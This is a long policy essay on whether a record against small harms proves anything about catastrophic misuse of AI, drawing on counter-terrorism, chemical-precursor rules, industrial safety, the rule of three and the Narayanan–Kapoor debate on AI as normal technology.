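OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. It reaches the Critical level if it could open new routes, and safeguards must then also cover development. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*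 (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in that field. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, a form of trusted access.

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026 and removed a promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

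A nuclear operator cannot lower the design basis threat just because a rival has lower security costs. AI developers write their own thresholds, run or commission most of the tests, and can revise their promises. Their separate track for catastrophic threats is therefore much weaker than the nuclear one, even though it has the same structure.

The two tracks inside these companies also overlap. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, a filter built for catastrophic risks alerted the account investigators. In the two toxin cases, the same filter let users through, but the company had grounds to ban them under an everyday rule about where it sells its service.

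### How far the division supports the sceptics

The people responsible for nuclear plants and plague bacteria specified a different adversary and devised a different test, rather than inferring from a low rate of shop theft or laboratory accidents that their sites were safe. This supports the sceptical claim that a record against small harms is weak evidence about large ones, since practitioners with a great deal to lose have acted on it.

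The existence of separate institutions is weaker evidence than it seems that everyday defences are useless against the worst attackers, because the division has other causes. Police and intelligence powers come from different laws, local and national governments have separate budgets, and legislators often set up a new body after a disaster because the public expects one. The FBI's experience suggests that incentives alone can justify a separate unit.

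The existence of a specialist body does not show that it works. No terrorists have attacked an American reactor with the force that the NRC describes, so mock attacks remain the main evidence that the guards would win. Reactors and registered laboratories are also few, and each has a fence and an owner, so a specialist body can control who enters. Nobody can restrict entry in the same way to the shops, banks and chemical suppliers that a plotter may use beforehand.

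### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators

Separate institutions must pass information to each other, and the best-known failure to do this happened inside the FBI. There was good reason for the separation. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme against domestic political groups, and it also spied on Martin Luther King. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* explains that presidents had claimed the power to order national security surveillance without a warrant, and that Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 in response to abuse of that power.

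Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court approves surveillance of foreign agents on different terms from an ordinary criminal warrant. Other courts read the act as allowing this surveillance only when its primary purpose was to gather intelligence, since detectives could otherwise have used it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases. Officials therefore worried that a judge might throw out a prosecution if prosecutors had directed the surveillance. In July 1995 the Justice Department issued formal procedures, which became known as "the wall", for sharing information between intelligence and criminal officials.

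In practice, staff restricted information sharing more than the rules required. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a study by a lawyer on the 9/11 Commission's staff, traces how this wall grew. The Federation of American Scientists notes in its summary of the study that the 1995 procedures did not cover information from the CIA or the National Security Agency, and that officials "widely misunderstood and misapplied" them.

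The separation between criminal and intelligence investigators mattered in August 2001, when the FBI learned that Khalid al Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, was in the United States. According to the 9/11 Commission, a criminal investigator in New York working on the bombing of the warship USS Cole asked to join the search. An analyst at headquarters told him that only intelligence agents could take part. He protested by email that someday somebody would die. The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead, and he had not found Mihdhar by 11 September. The Commission concluded that everybody involved had misunderstood the rules, which would have allowed the criminal investigators to look for Mihdhar.

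Congress loosened the legal test within weeks of the attacks, but this alone did not make agencies share information. In November 2009, the father of a young Nigerian man told American diplomats that he was worried about his son's extremism. Officials opened a file on the son but did not add his name to the database used for screening, and on Christmas Day he tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit.

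### What fusion centres achieved

After 2001, state and local governments set up fusion centres, offices where police and other agencies pool information and pass it to federal bodies. The Department of Homeland Security helped pay for them. In October 2012, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, a highly critical report on its two-year inquiry.

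Its investigators examined 13 months of reports that federal officers at the centres had drafted for the intelligence agencies. Reviewers at the department had cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaching privacy rules. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. They also examined four cases that the department had presented as successes, and could not confirm that the centres had contributed as much as it claimed. The department could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion.

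Some mistakes spread alarm. In 2011 the Illinois centre wrongly reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a local water system and burned out a pump. The login came from a contractor who was on holiday there.

The subcommittee's parent committee rejected the report, saying that fusion centres had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union. The centres' defenders also objected that the subcommittee had looked at one type of report over one period, while much of the centres' work is answering other agencies' questions. That is a fair reason not to call the centres worthless, but it is not evidence that they stopped an attack. We should expect few successes, since American police record millions of incidents for every terrorist plot.

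Local staff gave another explanation in interviews for *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011), a study of how tips reach counter-terrorism investigators. The 20 interviewees handled reports of suspicious activity. None of their organisations regularly used a rating scheme, and the interviewees tended to pass on anything that might conceivably concern terrorism. They rarely heard what became of these reports, so they had little chance to improve as an abuse team does, by learning which of its suspicions were right.

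### How investigators discovered American plots

The idea behind fusion centres was sound but poorly carried out, because ordinary policing and public tips had exposed many plots without them. The first report in the same project, by Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2010), analysed 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009 that aimed to kill people or wreck critical infrastructure. Attackers carried out 18, and the authorities stopped the other 68 (79 per cent).

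| Source of the first clue in the 68 foiled plots | Plots |
|---|---|
| Federal law enforcement | 20 |
| Members of the public | 20 |
| State or local police | 15 |
| Intelligence agencies | 13 |

In 12 cases the first clue came from an investigation that had nothing to do with terrorism. Half of these investigations concerned crimes that plotters sometimes commit to prepare, such as robbery or counterfeiting. In the other half, police came across the plot by chance, for example during a traffic stop. In another 12 cases the plotter had tried to recruit someone who was an informant or undercover agent, and using such people is specialist work. Linking separate pieces of information triggered the full investigation in only three of the 68 cases.

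In *The Plots that Failed*, a study of unsuccessful attacks, Dahl (2011) similarly found that most plots failed because the authorities obtained precise information about a specific group, usually through ground-level domestic police and security work.

These figures are the strongest evidence that everyday institutions help to prevent mass killing, but the study relied on public sources, so it probably misses abandoned plots and those that intelligence agencies stopped in secret. Some of the 68 might never have led to an attack. Nearly 30 per cent of plots by lone individuals were carried out, against 16 per cent of those by groups, perhaps because fewer people can inform on a lone attacker. Only seven of the 86 plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

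The everyday clue was also rarely enough by itself. In half of the foiled plots, investigators needed further searches, surveillance or links to other cases before they could open a full investigation. There were earlier clues in seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead, and in four of those seven the authorities did not follow them up properly. Almost a year before the 1999 Columbine school shooting, for example, police drafted a request to search the home of one of the killers, who had boasted online about building bombs, but they never carried out the search.

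The researchers excluded more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, such as arson at building sites. Police had stopped none of them in advance. Foiled vandalism may go unrecorded, but investigators gave these attacks lower priority, so the lack of foiled attacks probably also reflects a choice to spend more on preventing deaths than on preventing damage.

### A chemical order in Texas

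Strom and colleagues were puzzled that reports of someone stockpiling weapons or materials had never provided the first clue to a plot, since most attackers need such materials. In February 2011, a report of this kind did provide the first clue.

Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, ordered phenol, a chemical common in teaching laboratories that can also be used to make an explosive. He had already bought the two acids he needed with it. The supplier, Carolina Biological Supply, shipped the order before its staff became suspicious, its president told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI charges Saudi in alleged terrorism plot*, 2011). Aldawsari had arranged for a freight company, Con-way, to hold the package. Con-way trained its workers to spot suspicious shipments, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan-based company's security training leads to arrest of terror suspect*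 (2011). Truckinginfo's *Con-way Freight Helps Foil Terrorist Bomb Plot* reports that the company said the delivery matched its warning profiles and did not fit the chemical's normal commercial use.

Con-way sent the package back and called the Lubbock police, and on 1 February the supplier separately called the FBI. Aldawsari then told the supplier that he wanted the chemical for "off-campus, personal research", falsely claiming a link to a university. When the questions continued, he cancelled the order and tried another company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) reports that investigators found a journal showing he had planned an attack for years, bomb-making instructions, and lists of targets that included dams, nuclear power plants and the home of former President George W. Bush. The prosecutor said that Aldawsari might well have gone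 undetected without the two companies.

The companies noticed something odd even though nobody had complained about him or lost money to him, and without thousands of earlier bombers to compare him with. This undercuts much of the sceptical argument about detection. The case also depended on the specialists, because neither company could have searched his home or read his email, and he had started looking for another way to get the chemical after the refusal.

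### The European duty to report

American suppliers reported their suspicions voluntarily, whereas the European Union makes such reports compulsory. A 2013 EU law required sellers of certain explosives precursors, chemicals that can be used to make bombs, to report suspicious purchases "without undue delay". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines Explosives Precursors* (2024), the EU replaced it with a stricter law, which has applied since February 2021, because the threat from home-made explosives remained high and kept changing.

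The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bans sales of the most dangerous explosives precursors to the general public above set concentrations. A member state may license individuals to buy somewhat stronger products after checking their need and criminal record. Businesses can still buy the restricted chemicals, but the seller must ask for identification and the intended use, and keep the records for 18 months. A wider list of chemicals remains on general sale, but sellers must report suspicious transactions.

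That duty applies to shops and online marketplaces. The listed warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification or insists on paying in an odd way. Aldawsari would have shown at least one of these. The seller may refuse the sale, and must report a completed or attempted purchase within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious. Each country runs a contact point that takes reports day and night.

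The seller needs only "reasonable grounds" for suspecting that the customer means to make explosives. The law does not require that an attack be imminent, which was part of OpenAI's test in 2025, or that the customer have chosen a target. A lower threshold is easier to justify for chemical sales because many people write about violence but few buy these chemicals in strange combinations. A mistaken report may lead the police to call an innocent gardener, but it does not expose a private conversation.

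The duty to report suspicious sales works less well against a careful buyer. Each of the small purchases that Andrew Kehoe made before the Bath school bombing might look ordinary to a modern shopkeeper too. The national contact point could connect the purchases only if some of the sellers found their own sale odd enough to report.

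## What past success with small harms can prove

Many industrial companies saw minor injuries fall and concluded that a disaster had become less likely, though nuclear regulators did not treat a low rate of petty theft as proof that a reactor was safe from attack. Inferring the risk of large harms from the rate of small ones should work better for accidents than for deliberate misuse, because accidents have no attacker behind them. Industry has decades of data with which to check this inference.

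### Heinrich's triangle

The idea comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many also assumed that small and large accidents have the same causes. If so, a company that halves its near misses should also halve its major injuries, and it can judge its risk of disaster by counting minor injuries.

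Manuele (2011) calls this a myth in *Reviewing Heinrich*. Nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's records are missing. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also changed the ratio between editions without explanation, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*.

Missing records don't show that the ratio is wrong. Manuele's more important objection is that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. He describes a plant where the alarm for a toxic gas wore out over many years. Managers declined to replace it and cut the maintenance staff by a third, and supervisors let workers enter the area without testing the air. The alarm failed and a worker died. The managers could not have predicted this from a falling number of cuts and sprains.

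In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Yorio and Moore used records from more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine that had more minor incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next.

| One more of these in a year | Odds of a death the next year | Odds after allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
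|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury that cost working days | × 1.10 | No clear effect |
| Injury that needed treatment but cost no days | × 1.19 | No clear effect |
| Reportable incident without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Most of the link disappears in the last column because bigger mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths. Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio between minor incidents and deaths, but found that minor incidents carry some information about deaths. They expect a mine that reduces minor incidents to have fewer deaths, by "an unknown proportion".

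Incidents without injury may have predicted deaths because about three quarters of them were unplanned falls of rock, any of which could have killed a miner standing in its path. The study also counted any death, so it shows little about disasters that kill dozens.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by the former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

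The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, which can cause an explosion. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken its greatly improved injury rates for evidence that its process safety was acceptable, and that these rates helped to create "a false sense of confidence". BP's systems did not ensure that refineries inspected equipment and investigated near misses on time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, told BP to adopt new ways of measuring safety.

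Five years later, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had gone seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day's work. Executives from both companies were on board on 20 April 2010, partly to congratulate the crew, when gas from the Macondo well exploded and killed 11 workers. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that federal regulators had given both companies safety awards over the years, and that Transocean paid its top managers safety bonuses for the year of the disaster.

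Donald Winter chaired the engineers' inquiry that led to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). He told reporters that reducing lost time is important, "but that really doesn't have much to do with system safety" (Insurance Journal, 2012).

Two earlier events were better warnings. In December 2009 oil and gas rose up a well to another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, and only the emergency valves prevented a disaster. Transocean did not fully share the lessons with crews elsewhere. In March 2010 oil and gas flowed up the Macondo well for 33 minutes before anybody noticed. A lost-time record counts injuries, so it would not normally include events like these.

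Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon are famous because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often sites with good injury records are safe. The mine study is a fairer test, and it found a link, though a weak one. The evidence suggests that small incidents help predict disasters mainly when they could have become disasters themselves.

Counts of spam and card fraud are more like BP's injury rates than like the gas in the Macondo well. A suspicious order for plague bacteria or a foiled bomb plot is much closer to a near miss. Even these are less informative than industrial near misses, because attackers can learn from a failed attempt and try another method.

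### The rule of three

After Texas City, the Baker Panel warned that long periods without a disaster can make companies complacent. Such a period may seem more reassuring than a low injury rate because it concerns the harm people most want to avoid. Before the later Macondo blowout, the offshore industry had gone years without a major crisis, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*.

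Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much risk a clean record can rule out. Suppose a disaster has the same chance p of happening every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. If p were so large that this chance fell below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising. Setting the two equal gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 25 clean years, the yearly chance could therefore still be about 12 per cent (11.3 per cent without the approximation). At that rate, there would be a 70 per cent chance of at least one disaster in the next ten years. Showing by this method that the yearly chance is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 clean years. American airlines had gone just over a decade without a hijacking or bombing before September 2001, a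 record compatible with a yearly chance as high as about a quarter.

The 12 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate. There may be good reasons to think the true risk is far lower, for example because few people want to cause a catastrophe and fewer could manage it. But the clean record adds little to the confidence those reasons justify.

The limit is even weaker when the technology is changing, because the rule assumes that the risk stays the same. If the risk has grown by 20 per cent a year as the tools improved and spread, the early years were much safer than the present, so their lack of disasters is poor evidence about today. Twenty-five years without a disaster would then provide only as much evidence as about six years at today's risk, and the yearly chance could now be as high as 40 per cent. If the risk had doubled every year, they would provide only as much evidence as two.

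The record for powerful AI models that anyone can download is only a few years long. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that the absence of catastrophic misuse of such models "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". It is weak evidence, since it makes a very high risk unlikely, but three years without such misuse are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 63 per cent.

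### The argument between Narayanan, Kapoor and Thompson

The case for relying on resilience also rests partly on history. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that will take decades to transform the economy and that people can control by familiar means.

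They argue that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful, a difficulty Anthropic also describes in biology. The main defences against misuse should therefore be outside the model, such as email filters and secure browsers against phishing, and controls on materials against biological weapons.

They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Like Bernardi and colleagues, they think falling costs make such limits impractical, and they add that malicious users can ignore licensing rules. A society that relied on such limits would be badly exposed if somebody leaked a model. Limits would also push businesses onto fewer models, which would increase the risk of shared faults that already worries insurers.

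The journalist Derek Thompson replied in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He calls their essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, then asks what follows if it is wrong. He accepts much of their view on jobs but is more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify the government in stopping companies from selling products it considers too dangerous.

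Narayanan and Kapoor answered the same month in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not rule out such measures, but think these need a much stronger justification. Their evidence that ordinary measures can be enough comes mainly from four precedents.

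| Precedent | Were the losses recoverable? | Did attacks recur? | Was the damage bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worms | Mostly | Yes, often | Usually, to machines with the same flaw |
| Automated bug-finding tools | Mostly, once someone fixed the flaw | Yes, constantly | Usually, depending on what the software controlled |
| Encryption | Depends on the crime it concealed | Yes | Depends on the crime it concealed |
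| Information on making bombs | Not when people died | Small bombings did, very large ones seldom | Yes, by the amount of explosive |

Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, caused billions of dollars of damage, and the industry responded with better operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this was not painless. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society could tolerate that rough start because owners could usually clean their machines, but a similar start with a new pathogen would kill people.

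Automated bug-finding tools are a better precedent for attacks on computers. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. These tools have long found flaws on a scale that no human could, and anybody could download them. Defenders still benefited more than attackers, because they had better access to their own software and could repair it before an attack. This success depended on quick repairs, not on tolerating losses. Hospitals and power companies are often slow to update their systems, and nobody can vaccinate a population against a new virus in a few days.

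The encryption case shows mainly that restrictions can be a mistake. The US government limited exports of encryption software, sought a way to read private messages and investigated a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations reversed much of this, and online banking now depends on encryption. But the case is little guide to a technology that might give a plotter a weapon, because encryption only hides his messages.

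Bomb-making information is the closest match to catastrophic misuse, since no institution can reverse the deaths it can lead to. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that covers only people who knowingly help a crime by doing so. The instructions stayed available, and bombings on that scale remained rare in the United States. One reason is that a bomber also needs a large quantity of explosive, which governments and suppliers can watch for. An attacker using a pathogen that spreads between people would not need a large quantity of it.

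Narayanan and Kapoor also mention counterexamples. Terrorists' use of dynamite led Americans to accept more government surveillance, and nuclear weapons led to treaties, inspections and even military action. Even if all four precedents closely resembled advanced AI and all four counted as successes, the failure rate for the next technology could still be as high as 53 per cent, by the logic behind the rule of three.

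Narayanan and Kapoor might accept that calculation. They argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count. The same lack of similar events limits what worms and encryption can prove about biological weapons. But they don't need these precedents to prove safety, only to show that governments have feared new technologies before, sometimes wrongly, and that people who want severe restrictions should have to justify them.

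### Investment, and the months that limits might buy

Narayanan and Kapoor "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default", and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They want public money to test these organisations' defences, partly with AI, and they criticise the American government for doing too little.

They also make a practical argument against relying on limits. If downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, withholding a dangerous capability from the public delays access to it by only those months. They accept that checks before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. How useful that time is depends on the defence. A software company might fix most of its serious flaws in three months, but a country could not build a vaccine stockpile that quickly.

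AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the assumption that AI will develop in a familiar way. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, after which limits inferred from present systems would no longer hold. If that is right, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, and precedents from slower technologies would be even weaker evidence. The forecast is contested.

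*Always Account for Adaptation*, a blog essay that shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism, concedes that adaptation could fail if a capability is secret, held by few people and developed very suddenly. It also notes that most societies responded to COVID-19 far more vigorously than its author had expected in early 2020. This is fair evidence of how much people can change in an emergency, but the response came after the virus had spread, and millions of people died.

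Narayanan and Kapoor claim that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work against attackers who use AI. Controls on materials may well stop the same share of attempts as before, but that would not be enough if AI led many more people to try. Attackers also need equipment and practical skill, and AI might make that skill more common.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A laboratory can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Before filling the order, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If it finds a problem, it can refuse or report the order.

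Unlike a refund, screening works before anyone is hurt, and a company doesn't need a first victim to know that the smallpox virus is dangerous. But like background checks and the no-fly list, screening software most easily recognises what somebody has already listed. A buyer may also find a company that does not screen.

In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. The companies might have asked more questions of a buyer without a respectable organisation, but the result suggests that they stop far fewer dangerous orders than a catastrophic threat requires.

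Screening has been largely voluntary. A 2024 US government framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. A year after his order, Narayanan and Kapoor were still listing better screening among the measures governments should adopt, so the defence that best supports their case against the worst biological attacks was mostly a proposal.

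### Which measures count as resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience to include making harm less likely as well as less severe, so DNA screening qualifies. It would also count as adaptation in the framework of Bernardi and colleagues, because it acts after the AI capability has spread.

Jackson (2026) defends resilience for a different reason. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND, he argues that a country that copes well with frequent AI accidents and misuse will gain more from AI over time than one that merely develops it first. He bases his case on incidents that could cost billions of dollars, but he places them all "well below the threshold" of a national catastrophe. Insurance, backups and lessons from earlier failures suit losses of that kind.

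Two people can disagree about whether "resilience" can handle catastrophic misuse because one is thinking of refunds and the other of DNA screening. The sceptical argument applies mainly to defences like refunds, so a sceptic could support every biological measure that Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

Disagreement remains over restrictions on the AI models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor would let a company refuse to make a dangerous piece of DNA, but they generally oppose rules that stop people from obtaining a model that might help to design it. Both kinds of restriction inconvenience many honest users to stop a few attackers, but in their view materials and equipment are easier to control than software, and limits on software would also hold back defenders.

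How far that is true depends on things people can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to see which steps still stop them. Regulators could also regularly send test orders to DNA companies and publish the share each one refuses. The more companies still sent the DNA, the more protection restricting models would add, and the stronger the case would be for restricting them in the meantime.
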